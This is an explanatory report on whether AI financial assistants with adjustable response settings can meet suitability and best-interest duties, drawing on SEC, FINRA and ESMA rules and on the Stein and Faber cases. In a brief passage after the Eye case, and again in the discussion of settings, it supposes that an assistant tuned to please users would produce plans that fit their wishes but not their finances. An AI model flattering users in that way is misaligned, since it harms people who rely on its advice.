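# Can personalized AI financial guidance satisfy suitability and best-interest duties?

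## What an adviser owes a client, and what changes when the adviser is software

In most rich countries, a firm that recommends investments to members of the public must first learn about the client, and may then recommend only what fits that client's finances, needs, objectives and tolerance for risk. Regulators call this suitability. In the United States, it is now part of a broader best-interest duty to put the client's interest first when advising. Exactly what that duty requires depends on the law and the type of firm.

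Lawmakers wrote these duties with human advisers in mind, but software has been giving investment advice to the public since around 2010. Robo-advisers came first. They are registered advisers that build portfolios by algorithm, usually from an online questionnaire. AI assistants, which came later, discuss money in open conversation, and many let users choose fewer warnings, fewer follow-up questions, a more agreeable tone or a higher default risk tolerance. Any such control or standing instruction is a response setting. A human adviser who hears "stop warning me and treat me as a risk-taker" can weigh the request against the rest of the client's file, but software may simply apply it.

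Whether that breaks any rule depends first on what the adviser owed the client.

### Who owes which duty

US law treats brokers and investment advisers differently. Brokers carry out trades, usually for a commission, and may also recommend them. Investment advisers sell advice or manage the client's portfolio, usually for a yearly percentage of the assets. Many firms hold both licences, and their duty depends on the role they are acting in at the time.

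Since June 2020, brokers who make recommendations to retail customers (people investing for personal, family or household purposes) have had to follow Regulation Best Interest, a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. *Regulation best interest*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), divides the duty into four obligations: disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and internal compliance. Response settings matter mostly for the care obligation. Under it, a broker must understand a recommendation's risks, rewards and costs well enough to believe that it could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers. The broker also needs a reasonable basis to believe that it is in this particular customer's best interest, given the customer's profile. If the broker recommends a series of trades, the series must not be excessive, even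 if each trade would be acceptable on its own.

Much of this wording comes from an older rule, *2111. Suitability*, issued by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers. That rule contains a three-part test that is almost the same. FINRA stopped applying the rule wherever Regulation Best Interest applies, explaining in the Federal Register (2020) that a broker who meets the best-interest standard necessarily meets the suitability standard too. The old rule still governs other recommendations, such as those to institutions, and decades of suitability cases still show the least that a retail customer can expect. Brokers now face a new round of SEC reviews under Regulation Best Interest, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026).

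Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules define it. Courts and the agency have developed it from common law, and the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) sets out the result. The fiduciary duty combines a duty of care, which includes giving advice that is suitable and in the client's best interest, with a duty of loyalty, which forbids advisers from putting their own interests ahead of the client's. Advisers must also "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends", so the client decides what the money is for and the adviser uses judgment about how to achieve those goals.

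The two regimes differ most in timing. Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation, and the broker normally has no duty to monitor the account afterwards. An adviser's fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship, but the amount of monitoring it requires depends on the arrangement. The SEC expects a good deal of monitoring from an adviser who collects a continuing fee on the client's assets, and probably none from one who sold a single financial plan for a one-time fee. A robo-adviser that charges an annual percentage of the assets it manages falls in the first group.

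For an ordinary client, the two standards differ less than their terminology suggests. SEC staff wrote in their *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations that the standards "generally yield substantially similar results". The bulletin has no legal force, but it is a practical guide to how the staff expect firms to behave.

The UK and the EU use suitability as the main test. The EU's MiFID II directive and similar rules from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority require a firm that gives advice or manages portfolios to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). The firm must recommend only what suits the client on all three. If a client buys a complex product without advice, the firm checks only whether the client knows enough to understand the risks.

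### How advice is meant to work

The work starts with the client profile, the facts a firm holds about a client. For brokers, Regulation Best Interest lists age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon the client may have to turn investments into cash) and risk tolerance. The profile also includes any other information the customer may disclose in connection with the recommendation, which FINRA tells brokers they must consider. This last item matters more in a conversation than on a form. A user who mentions that he expects to lose his job, then asks three messages later which fund to buy, has arguably added to his profile.

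If a client leaves questions blank, a broker may not fill the gaps with assumptions, according to FINRA, but can still make a recommendation if the remaining facts give a reasonable basis for it. SEC staff say a firm should generally decline to advise until it has sufficient information.

Once a firm has a client's answers, it may usually rely on them without investigating, unless there is a red flag, meaning information that should make it doubt an answer or whether a product suits the client. FINRA says a broker may be unable to rely on the answers alone if, for example, the questions were confusing or misleading, or the client shows clear signs of diminished mental capacity. If a client picks objectives that appear inconsistent, the firm should find out what the client meant. In the SEC's view, an adviser who made a reasonable inquiry is not at fault if the client misled the adviser about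 the facts behind the advice. A firm may have to ask again if it learns that a client has retired or divorced.

To form a recommendation, an adviser needs to know the product as well as the client. SEC staff want firms to start with a broad range of reasonably available alternatives and narrow it to fit the client's profile, rather than pick a product first and compare it with others afterwards. Sometimes nothing the firm sells is in the client's best interest, and recommending the least bad product would then breach the duty. Risky and complex products call for what the SEC terms heightened scrutiny. How the client buys can also matter. The SEC notes that a given security may be in the best interest of a client with a conservative objective if she pays cash, but not if she borrows to buy it.

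A broker must also disclose in writing, at or before the recommendation, the role it is acting in, its fees, the limits of what it offers and its conflicts of interest. Advisers owe full and fair disclosure of every material fact about the relationship, and the standard form they file and give to clients must explain the material risks of each significant strategy. The SEC holds that disclosure and consent can keep a conflict of interest from being a violation in itself, but that they do not satisfy the duty to act in the client's best interest. This limit will come up repeatedly with AI assistants.

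Finally, the firm keeps records. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, it also required brokers to keep certain information that they collect from retail customers or give to them. Writing down the reasons for each recommendation is mostly prudent rather than required. Under the suitability rule, FINRA lets firms match their documentation to the risk, so a large, established company's stock needs little and a complicated product needs more. It also warns that documentation does not cure an unsuitable recommendation. The SEC staff consider records particularly important where a recommendation looks inconsistent with the client's objectives. For generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 guidance to brokers, suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and track which version of a model was used. If users can change the settings, such a log would be of limited help unless it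 also showed which settings were on.

### Willingness to lose money, and the ability to

Risk tolerance is how much risk a client is willing to take, usually as the client states it. Risk capacity is how much loss a client can bear without missing essential goals. People often confuse the two, and official wording does not always make the difference clear. Neither FINRA nor the SEC treats willingness alone as enough, but FINRA's guidance includes capacity in its definition of risk tolerance, which is a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for greater potential returns. The SEC mentions the two separately, saying an adviser should consider whether it is recommending investments only to clients who "can and are willing to tolerate the risks".

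Other items in the profile also reflect the client's capacity for risk, chiefly finances, time horizon and liquidity needs. FINRA notes that a long horizon generally allows a customer to take more risk, but that some customers do not want to and others are unable to. The SEC staff say that even a client who could withstand a heavy loss from a complex product may have no good reason to own it.

A hypothetical example shows the difference in dollars. A 61-year-old client has $240,000 and will withdraw $20,000 a year starting at age 64. She tells an AI assistant to skip warnings and treat her as aggressive, the industry's label for an investor who wants mostly stocks and accepts large swings in value. Suppose stocks then fall 40% and her other assets hold their value.

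| Share in stocks | Loss | Savings left | Loss in years of withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% ($216,000) | $86,400 | $153,600 | about 4.3 |
| 40% ($96,000) | $38,400 | $201,600 | about 1.9 |

Before the fall, her savings would have covered 12 years of withdrawals, ignoring growth and inflation. Afterwards they would cover about 7.7 years if 90% was in stocks and about 10.1 years if 40% was. Prices may well recover, but if the fall comes close to her 64th birthday, she may have to sell stocks at low prices to pay her bills, and she would miss any later recovery on the stocks she had sold.

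An adviser could still probably defend holding a good deal more than 40% in stocks. Stocks have historically returned more than bonds over long periods, and a woman of 61 may need her money to last for another 25 or 30 years. The adviser would have to base that defence on her whole situation, though, and her choice of "aggressive" is only part of it. That setting changes her stated risk tolerance but not her capacity to bear losses. A pension she had forgotten to mention would raise that capacity, as would a decision to work until 67.

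An adviser can't ignore the setting either, because it is information from the client about what she wants. But it fits poorly with withdrawals that begin in three years, so a careful adviser would ask her about the mismatch before relying on the setting.

### Advice and the client's own orders

She could also buy the 90% portfolio herself. Suitability and Regulation Best Interest govern recommendations, and a recommendation is a communication a client would reasonably take as a suggestion to act. Neither rule defines the word. FINRA decides case by case and offers examples. A brochure that explains the risks and benefits of buying with borrowed money is generally not a recommendation, but telling a customer to buy that way is. A call centre that tells a customer he may keep his investments at the firm has described an option without suggesting that he take it.

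The more specific a communication is, the closer it comes to being a recommendation. FINRA's suitability rule exempts general education, including suggested percentages of stocks and bonds if they come from a generally accepted model, carry the right disclosures and name no particular security. An AI assistant could lose that exemption partway through an answer by naming a fund. Investment advisers' fiduciary duty is broader and applies to all the investment advice they give clients, including advice about strategy. A robo-adviser that told the 61-year-old to hold 90% in stocks would have to justify the figure even if it named no fund.

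If a client decides on a trade herself and her broker only carries it out, the broker has not made a recommendation. In one of FINRA's examples, a customer decides on his own to buy something that is not a security, then asks his broker which securities he should sell to pay for it. The broker is responsible for the advice on what to sell, but not for the customer's decision to buy. So the duties usually forbid an adviser to recommend an unsuitable investment, even if the client agrees to it, but they do not always prevent the client from buying it. Separate rules restrict some purchases, such as options, even for customers who take no advice.

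FINRA cites decisions holding that a broker who trades in a customer's account without informing her has implicitly recommended those trades. That reasoning could matter for AI agents, which can choose and place trades as well as discuss them.

### What changes with software

A registered firm, meaning a broker or adviser that a financial regulator licenses and supervises, owes the same duties whether a person or a program talks to the client. The SEC expressly applied its 2019 interpretation to robo-advisers. FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral and tells brokers that the rules still apply to generative AI. So far, it has found that brokers use generative AI mainly to make internal work more efficient, above all to summarize documents and extract information from them.

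Software does change how much control the client can have over the process. The 61-year-old's instruction contains two requests that affect different stages. "Skip warnings" affects the explanation, and a firm might honour it in conversation while still delivering every disclosure in writing. "Treat me as aggressive" affects the profile, at an earlier stage, and can change what the software recommends. A setting that stopped follow-up questions would interfere with checking her answers. One that made the assistant more agreeable might bias the recommendation toward what she had already proposed.

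It may also be unclear who the adviser is. The assistant may belong to the client's broker, or to a technology company with no financial licence, whose legal position is unsettled. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, acknowledged in February 2026 that whether AI tools could count as investment advice or require registration was an open question. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have since pressed the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, on advice and trading through AI agents. Their concerns include brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

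Which of an adviser's duties can a response setting affect? Does responsibility for the result fall on the client who chose the setting, the firm that offered it, or the company that built the model?

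## Brokers whose clients wanted more risk: the Stein and Faber decisions

Brokers accused of reckless advice have long argued that the client wanted the risk. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) disciplined most US brokers until FINRA replaced it in 2007, and brokers could appeal its decisions to the SEC. The SEC's opinions on those appeals are the closest precedents for cases where a client tells an AI assistant to stop being careful.

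### Jack Stein and the altered card

The clearest example is the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Jack H. Stein* (2003). Stein's client, Ellen Azriel, was a hospital social worker, aged 56 and recently widowed when they met in 1992. In March 1994 she moved an account worth about $78,000, holding municipal bonds and Ford preferred stock, from Merrill Lynch to Stein. The new account form listed her annual income as $25,000, her net worth as $100,000 and her investment objective as income. Stein signed the form, but Azriel apparently did not.

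Two months later, Stein opened a margin account for her, which let her buy securities with borrowed money. He began recommending speculative oil, gas, copper and gold shares, and by the end of 1994 speculative securities made up 43% of her portfolio. In early 1995 he changed the original form by hand, adding "spec" to her objectives and raising her income to $55,000 and her net worth to $150,000. (Customers of the trading apps Robinhood and Webull would later edit their own answers.) A form for a second account, dated March 1995, listed the lower figures again. By the end of that year, the speculative share of her portfolio had reached 90%.

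Buying on margin increased her potential losses. The opinion does not give the size of her loan, but suppose a client has $78,000 of her own and borrows another $39,000 to buy shares. If the shares fall 30%, she loses $35,100, which is 45% of her own money, and she still owes interest on the loan.

Stein also traded heavily. Regulators measure trading by the turnover rate, which is the cost of a year's purchases divided by the average amount invested. The SEC treats a rate above six as evidence of excessive trading, and has sometimes found lower rates excessive. The rate in Azriel's account averaged 5.12 over about two years and reached 11.96 in the busiest stretch. Her commissions and margin interest came to about $39,000, half of what she had started with. By November 1997 she had $38,345 left, although withdrawals of more than $19,000 explain part of the fall.

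Stein admitted recommending the trades, so his defence rested on what Azriel had wanted. He said she had asked him to understate her wealth on the forms to hide assets from the tax authorities. The SEC found no good evidence of hidden assets. Her tax returns matched the lower figures, and Stein's own estimates of her net worth ranged from about $150,000 to $500,000 during the case. In any event, a broker must work from the concrete information the client has supplied and may not guess what else she owns.

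He also argued that Azriel understood the risks and had sought growth and speculation. The forms at the next two firms she followed him to listed those objectives. The SEC did not decide what she had asked for, and it held that the answer would not matter. Even if a customer "affirmatively seeks to engage in highly speculative or otherwise aggressive trading", the broker must not recommend trades incompatible with the customer's financial profile. Explaining the risks does not make such a recommendation suitable.

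Finally, Stein pointed out that Azriel had received a confirmation of every trade. The cases he relied on were about fraud, where a client's knowledge helps to show whether the broker meant to deceive. A broker can breach the suitability rule without intending any harm, so Azriel's knowledge of the trades was no defence.

It did help reduce his penalty. An NASD panel had suspended him for a year, but the NASD's appeal body cut that to three months, citing his settlement with Azriel and the confirmations she had received, among other things. The SEC upheld the shorter suspension and a $25,000 fine. A log showing that a user chose a risky setting might similarly reduce a firm's penalty, even if it could not excuse the recommendation.

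### Dane Faber and the client who wanted bonds

A year later, the SEC stated the rule in *In the Matter of the Application of Dane S. Faber* (2004): "A recommendation is not suitable merely because the customer acquiesces in the recommendation." The recommendation must also fit the customer's financial situation and needs. Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chair, was one of the five commissioners who decided the case.

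Faber's client, Donna McKinzie, had not asked for more risk. She was a bookkeeper in her early fifties who earned about $21,000 to $32,000 a year and had only ever held bank accounts and certificates of deposit. She told Faber that she planned to retire in 12 years and wanted bonds, and at first he bought them. Then, in mid-1997, he told her that a share offering could triple her money in a short time. The company, Interbet, planned to run online casino games but had no working games and no revenue.

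Faber sold all of McKinzie's bonds and put $52,215, more than two-thirds of her liquid assets, into Interbet. She lost nearly all of it within two months. The SEC upheld his bar from the industry and an order to repay $82,220 to McKinzie and another client. It also found that he had committed fraud by hiding Interbet's condition and falsely describing the shares as an initial public offering. Because McKinzie's consent was badly informed, *Faber* is weaker authority than *Stein* for a client who knows exactly what she is asking for.

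The two cases show that a client's wish for less risk counts for more than a wish for more risk. The SEC held McKinzie's request for bonds against Faber, but Azriel's supposed wish for speculation could not help Stein. In effect, the client's willingness and her finances each set a limit on risk, and a recommendation has to stay within the lower one. If a response setting works the same way, a user can lower the limit by turning caution up, but turning caution down raises it only as far as her finances allow.

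### Erdos, Eye and Bruff

The rule long predates Stein's case. In *Eugene J. Erdos, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1984), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld sanctions against Erdos, a broker who had made more than 130 trades in a year for a 75-year-old widow. He earned about $25,000 in commissions while her portfolio fell from about $115,000 to $90,000. Erdos said she had never told him her age or her full finances. The court said he should have acted cautiously based on the facts he had. *Duty of a Brokerage Firm*, an article on a law firm's website, quotes the SEC's earlier opinion in the case, in which the agency said that even if the widow wanted "quick profits", Erdos could not ignore her situation.

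The same article quotes the SEC's opinions on Charles Eye (1991) and Clyde Bruff (1992). Eye's client was an unemployed single mother of two who was studying full time. According to the evidence, she wanted growth and a large cash flow after a divorce, and Eye recommended buying on margin. The SEC held that her request for more income was "not a warrant to escalate risks unduly". If only a dangerous plan could produce the income she wanted, Eye should have advised against it. The result would have been the same even if she had held about $70,000 elsewhere.

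Bruff recommended options trading to an elderly couple near retirement, the Pattersons, as a way to recover earlier losses. The husband agreed, then realized that he lacked the expertise to monitor the account. The SEC said that even if the couple had wanted speculative trading, Bruff had to "counsel them in a manner consistent with their financial situation". (A second Bruff decision, from 1998, concerns excessive trading.)

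A recommendation can be unsuitable even when the amount is small. In another case that the SEC cited in both *Stein* and *Faber*, a broker advised a 75-year-old widow worth no more than $35,000 to put $2,300, about 7% of her wealth, into a company that was losing money. Her interest in speculative shares did not excuse his advice.

*Eye* is the most awkward of these decisions for an AI assistant tuned to please its users. If a user asks for a plan to double her income, the assistant will probably produce one, even when the only suitable answer is that no such plan fits her finances.

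### When the client will not say

Stein claimed to know about assets that his client had kept off the form. More often, a client declines to answer. FINRA says that asking is ordinarily enough effort to get the information, but it bans brokers from filling the gaps with assumptions, citing *Stein*. The firm may take account of investments the client holds elsewhere only if it knows her overall portfolio, she agrees to that approach and there are no red flags about the other holdings. If a client with $78,000 in her account mentions that she has "plenty more" but gives no details, the broker should not recommend shares that would be suitable only if she had the rest.

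A broker can also decide in advance that a fact is irrelevant and not ask about it, but FINRA's rule requires a specific, documented reason. A setting that turns off follow-up questions is hard to reconcile with that requirement. If the assistant asks about savings and the user declines to answer, the firm is in the same position as any broker whose client withholds information. But if the setting stopped the assistant from asking, the firm would have trouble showing that it had made a reasonable effort to find out.

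A supplementary provision of FINRA's suitability rule, 2111.02, bars firms and brokers from disclaiming any responsibilities under the rule. A line in the settings menu saying that the user accepts responsibility for suitability would therefore not change the firm's duty under that rule. Written waivers and the UK's "insistent clients", who want to act against their adviser's recommendation, raise related questions.

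Under the suitability rule, a firm need not judge whether a recommendation suits a particular customer if that customer has at least $50 million in assets, the firm reasonably believes the customer can evaluate the risks, and the customer affirmatively states that it is exercising independent judgment. FINRA does not accept silence as such a statement. The exemption once covered wealthy individuals too, but Regulation Best Interest has no such exception for people investing their own money.

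### Trades the broker did not recommend

All of these brokers had recommended the investments that got them into trouble. Most orders that clients think of themselves fall outside the suitability rule. The law professors Black and Gross (2003) write in *Economic Suicide* that courts hold a broker liable for a customer's losses only if he made an unsuitable recommendation, controlled the account or misstated a material fact. He does not have to stop a customer who makes her own decisions from ruining herself, even if he knows that she does not understand the risks.

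*Duty of a Brokerage Firm* extends *Eye* and *Bruff*, arguing that brokers must protect clients from their own poor decisions and from other people's suggestions. The passages it quotes do not support that, because each concerns a broker who was advising the client on the strategy at issue.

A broker who in practice makes the decisions in an account can owe much wider duties, even if the client never formally handed over control. Black and Gross found that arbitrators, who decide most disputes between customers and brokers, sometimes awarded damages where a court would not. But they noted that the duty to refuse a client's wish to speculate applied "at least in the context of disciplinary proceedings". A client who instead sues for federal securities fraud has to prove intent or something close to it, and her own consent may count against her.

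For software, a lot depends on whether it gives information or makes a recommendation. Black and Gross describe two examples from NASD guidance issued in 2001. A firm makes a recommendation when it analyses a customer's financial or online activity and sends her specific investment suggestions, but not when it offers a search tool that lets customers look up data on a wide range of stocks.

Under FINRA's rule, an AI assistant also makes a recommendation when it explicitly advises a client to hold a security, even if the broker had no part in her buying it, but not when it says nothing. If the 61-year-old buys her 90% stock portfolio without advice and then asks her broker's assistant whether to keep it, an answer of "stay the course" would need to be suitable for her.

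### What survives under Regulation Best Interest

*Stein* and *Faber* interpreted an NASD rule that FINRA replaced in 2012. FINRA said the new rule kept the old one's core features and that earlier interpretations still applied unless they conflicted with the new text. In 2020, Regulation Best Interest displaced the FINRA rule for retail customers.

The cases still matter because, by FINRA's reasoning, a recommendation that fails the suitability test cannot satisfy Regulation Best Interest. A broker who acted as Stein did would have no better defence today, and a breach of the new rule does not require intent either. The bar on disclaimers also has a counterpart in Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which voids any agreement to waive compliance with rules made under the Act, including Regulation Best Interest.

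The older cases set only a minimum, though. A recommendation that would have survived in 2003 could fail today because of newer duties on costs, alternatives and conflicts. Although *Faber* and *Bruff* both state that recommendations must be in the customer's best interests, Bloomberg Law's *When Precedent Doesn't Really Stand for That Proposition* traces Regulation Best Interest to the difference between "suitable" and "best interest". There would have been much less need for a new rule if the old cases had already closed that gap.

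### Is this paternalism?

Erdos told the appeals court that the suitability rule infringed his customer's constitutional right to exercise her free will. The court held that he could not assert his customer's rights, and it did not address the merits of the argument.

The objection still deserves an answer, because a competent adult may gamble, start a restaurant or lend money to her brother without a regulator asking whether she can afford it. If she tells her broker that she wants speculative shares and understands the danger, it is not obvious why the SEC should know better. Incentives are also a concern. Black and Gross quote a court that feared giving speculators an "insurance policy", letting them keep their gains and sue over their losses. That court was refusing to hold brokers liable for trades they had not recommended, but a client who demands risky recommendations could try the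 same thing.

The usual reply is that the client remains free to act, and nothing in *Stein* would have prevented Azriel from ordering gold-mining shares herself. The rule restricts what a professional may endorse, because clients rely on professionals. *Professional Responsibilities of Broker-Dealers* (Mundheim, 1965), an early and influential article on suitability, bases the doctrine on that reliance. It quotes a former NASD chairman who compared a good broker to a doctor, who does not give a patient the wrong medicine just because the patient wants it. Competence alone does not remove the reliance. *Stockbroker Sanctioned For Trades For Client She Thought Was Autistic*, a commentary on a disciplinary settlement, notes that a customer may be competent to make her own decisions and still be entitled to suitable recommendations.

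Mundheim accepted that the doctrine protects an investor partly from "his own greed", and he wanted it to go further than US law has gone by requiring brokers to check the risk even of trades they had not recommended. But he would also have let a broker sell a client what she wanted after warning her in terms she could understand. If she refused to disclose her finances, the broker would not have had to stop her.

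*Stein* suggests a second reason for the rule. A broker who earns commissions has a motive to conclude that his client wants more risk, and Stein wrote the client's new objective on the form himself. This reason is weaker for an AI assistant whose user picks "aggressive" from a menu, because the record of her choice is more trustworthy. It still applies, though, because the firm designs the menu and may earn more when she trades more.

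The reply also has a drawback. If a client has firmly decided to speculate, her broker can fill her order but is not allowed to help her choose among speculative shares if none of them suits her. She may well choose worse ones on her own.

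## What regulators told robo-advisers about conflicting answers and client-chosen portfolios

Stein rewrote his client's profile by hand. At a robo-adviser, the client fills in her own profile, and often nobody at the firm reads it before the software builds her portfolio. This removes a broker with a reason to exaggerate her appetite for risk, but also the person who might have noticed that her answers conflicted.

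Regulators in the US and Europe have told firms how to deal with conflicting answers, and SEC staff have also discussed clients who reject the recommended portfolio and pick another. They had online forms in mind, but the same two problems arise when a client in conversation with an AI adviser gives an instruction such as "treat me as aggressive".

### The SEC staff's guidance

On February 23, 2017, the SEC announced guidance for robo-advisers from its investment management staff (SEC, 2017). The law firm Morgan Lewis includes the full text in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), its collection of documents on digital advice.

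The staff had reviewed a range of questionnaires. Some robo-advisers built a portfolio from a client's age, income and financial goals, while others also asked about time horizon, risk tolerance or living expenses. Some forms gave clients no room to explain their answers, and some firms had no way for employees to ask follow-up questions.

Given those limits, the staff wanted firms to consider whether the form gathers enough information to support both the initial recommendation and later advice. They set no minimum number of questions, but a very short form could easily miss something important about the 61-year-old. If it recorded only her age, her income and the goal "retirement", the firm would not learn that she will start withdrawing $20,000 a year at 64, and that date probably matters more to her portfolio than her income does.

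Questions also need to be clear, with examples or pop-up explanations if necessary. If asked "What is your time horizon?", she might answer three years, when her withdrawals begin, or thirty, when she expects to stop needing the money. Those answers lead to very different portfolios.

The staff suggested that when a client's answers appear to conflict, the form could alert her and invite her to reconsider, or the system could flag the answers for the firm to follow up. One of the staff's examples was a client who wants a conservative strategy but mostly high-yield bonds, which pay more because the borrower is more likely to default. Another was an elderly client who gives a long time horizon. He may be investing for his grandchildren, so the firm should ask him before assuming he made a mistake.

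An alert is cheap and immediate, but the client can clear it by changing whichever answer is easiest to change. If the form tells the 61-year-old that "aggressive" does not fit withdrawals in three years, she could change the three to ten. A flag for follow-up can keep her original answers unchanged until someone contacts her, but it costs more and may delay the account.

The staff also addressed clients who choose their own portfolios. Many robo-advisers let a client choose a portfolio more or less aggressive than the recommended one by moving a slider or changing a risk score, sometimes without any chance to discuss it with an adviser. The client may end up with a portfolio that the firm considers unsuitable for them. The staff said that a firm should consider explaining why other portfolios may be more appropriate, perhaps in a pop-up box that points out the mismatch, but did not tell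 firms to block the client's choice.

This is broadly consistent with *Stein*, because the firm recommended one portfolio and the client chose another. But a robo-adviser usually continues to manage and rebalance the chosen portfolio for a fee, and the staff did not explain how one warning applies to years of later management. Since an adviser's fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship, a firm would be unwise to treat the client's one-time choice as permanent consent.

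### Whether the guidance still stands

Staff statements have no legal force and create no new obligations, according to the SEC's *Modified or Withdrawn Staff Statements* (2025). The Commission has neither approved nor disapproved them, according to its *Topical Reference Guide*. A firm could skip all the pop-up boxes suggested in the 2017 guidance and still comply with the law if it found another way to give suitable advice.

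There is no clear sign that the staff have withdrawn the guidance, but the SEC's website is inconclusive. The guidance is missing from the SEC's *Information and Guidance Updates*, an archive last reviewed or updated in February 2026, but so is every guidance update from 2015, so its absence is weak evidence of withdrawal. The archive includes notices of several batches of withdrawn staff letters, and none of their titles mentions robo-advisers. The SEC's list of withdrawn statements is not exhaustive.

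A withdrawal would have a limited effect because the Commission's own 2019 interpretation also covers robo-advisers, and the SEC enforced the duty to give suitable advice long before robo-advisers existed. In a 1989 case that the staff cited, an adviser put clients who wanted low-risk investments into uncovered options, which can lose far more than the client receives for selling them.

No newer rule on advisers' software has replaced the guidance. The SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive data analytics but withdrew it in June 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Recent SEC Administration Changes*.

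### FINRA on capacity, and ESMA on self-assessment

FINRA had already addressed similar issues in its *Report on Digital Investment Advice* of March 2016. The report's effective practices include assessing both a customer's risk capacity and "risk willingness", and addressing contradictory answers. FINRA's suitability guidance, by contrast, combines capacity and willingness under "risk tolerance". According to the legal commentary site JD Supra, FINRA applied the same profiling principles to algorithms as to human advisers. The report predates Regulation Best Interest, so a broker who follows it today must also meet the newer standard.

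The EU's European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives much more detailed instructions. *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2022) took effect in October 2023. National regulators and firms must "make every effort to comply", and regulators that do not intend to comply must tell ESMA why.

ESMA tells firms not to rely unduly on clients' views of themselves. A firm should ask a client about her income, debts and other commitments rather than whether she has enough money to invest. It should test her understanding of a product with multiple-choice questions rather than ask whether she understands it. It should also ask how large a loss she would accept over a given period, rather than whether she feels comfortable taking risks.

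The SEC staff's consistency checks would miss some of the problems these questions are meant to catch. A client who exaggerates her experience, wealth and appetite for risk may still answer consistently. ESMA warns that overestimation may be more common when clients use an automated system with little or no human contact.

If a client's answers conflict, ESMA expects the firm to contact the client and resolve any material inconsistency, such as little knowledge or experience combined with an aggressive attitude to risk. Firms also need procedures to ensure that clients can bear any possible losses from the investments, however willing they are to take risk.

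ESMA also covers clients who change their answers to qualify for a product. It suggests that firms check for profiles that change too often or just before a recommended investment, and refer those cases to compliance staff. Robinhood's and Webull's systems for approving options customers lacked effective checks of this kind. When new information makes a client's profile riskier, the firm should tell the client.

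ESMA said in its *Report on Call for Evidence on the retail investor journey* (2026) that it would consider updating these guidelines where necessary. Some firms and consumer groups had asked for a simplified suitability test for simple products, and some respondents wanted questionnaires that adapt to earlier answers. ESMA replied that its current guidelines already allow digital and dynamic questionnaires.

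### The 61-year-old fills in the form

A questionnaire built on this guidance would ask the 61-year-old about her circumstances before acting on her request to be treated as an aggressive investor. Suppose she answers as follows.

| Question | Her answer | What it tells the firm |
|---|---|---|
| When will you start using this money, and how much will you need? | At 64, $20,000 a year | Withdrawals start in three years, at about 8% of today's savings |
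| What could you live on instead if markets fell? | Nothing else | She could not easily postpone withdrawals |
| What have you invested in before? | Stock and bond funds, for 20 years | She has experience of ordinary funds |
| How much could you accept losing in a year? | $24,000 | She would accept a 10% loss |

Her request conflicts with the last answer. In the earlier example, a 40% fall in stocks would cost her $86,400 if she had 90% of her savings in them. To keep the loss to $24,000, she could hold only about 25% in stocks. The form should show her both dollar figures and ask which better reflects what she wants.

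Suppose she replies that she had not thought it through and could accept a loss of $90,000. Her answers about willingness now agree, so they would pass a simple consistency check. But the firm still has to compare the new figure with her finances.

If she needs at least 10 years of withdrawals, or $200,000, she can afford to lose $40,000. To limit her loss to that amount if stocks fall 40%, she can hold about 42% of her money in stocks. Averaging lets a high willingness to take risk offset a limited ability to absorb losses. A program that averaged 42% with the 90% she is willing to hold would put her at 66%, and the same fall would then leave her with fewer than nine years of withdrawals.

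Like the earlier example, this calculation is deliberately simple, and a fuller model of her finances might justify more than 42%.

If she then moves the slider to 90%, a US robo-adviser following the staff's guidance would explain why it considers a less risky portfolio more appropriate. A useful warning would mention her withdrawals at 64, since a generic line such as "Investments can go down as well as up" would not explain the mismatch. The firm should show this warning even though she asked to skip warnings, because the staff offered such explanations as a way for the firm to act in her best interest.

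A European robo-adviser would have less freedom to accept her choice. ESMA applies the suitability standard both to recommendations and to investments that a firm makes on a client's behalf, so the firm could not manage an unsuitable portfolio for her just because it had shown her a pop-up box. Firms should not give the impression that the client decides what is suitable. She could still buy ordinary funds herself through a service that gives no advice. ESMA notes that such a service need not test her knowledge for simple products if it meets certain legal conditions.

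### An easier standard for software?

Critics object that regulators judge robo-advisers more leniently than human advisers. A human adviser who chose a client's portfolio knowing only the client's age, income and goals would have trouble defending the choice. The SEC's staff observed robo-advisers relying on roughly that much information, but responded with a list of factors firms "may wish to consider".

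Massachusetts's securities regulator was much less accommodating. It stated on April 1, 2016 that robo-advisers might not be able to register there as investment advisers because they fell short as fiduciaries. One reason it gave was that they did not analyse a client's whole portfolio. NAPA, an association of retirement-plan advisers, describes an analysis of FINRA's 2016 report that similarly concludes that a robo-adviser's advice is likely to be deficient unless a trained professional steps in. That claim is stronger than those in FINRA's own summary, which treats contradictory answers as a problem for firms to manage.

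Defenders of robo-advisers reply that the duty depends on what the client hired the firm to do. According to an article in the National Law Review, the SEC's staff accepted that robo-advisers may define and limit the scope of their services. ESMA similarly allows a firm to collect less information when it advises on a small part of a client's money than when it advises on everything she owns, but the advice must meet the same suitability standard.

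The reply is convincing about questions outside the agreed service. A robo-adviser that invests $5,000 for a client's holiday does not need to ask about her will. But a narrow scope does not excuse a firm for ignoring facts that the agreed service depends on. If the 61-year-old hires a robo-adviser to invest all her retirement savings, it needs to know when she will spend them. The SEC's staff also warned firms not to imply that they offer a comprehensive financial plan if they ignore a client's taxes or debts.

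Some people in the industry shared the critics' concern. At an SEC forum in November 2016, Mark Goines, vice chairman of the online adviser Personal Capital, warned that an algorithm with minimal input might not fully account for the client's circumstances.

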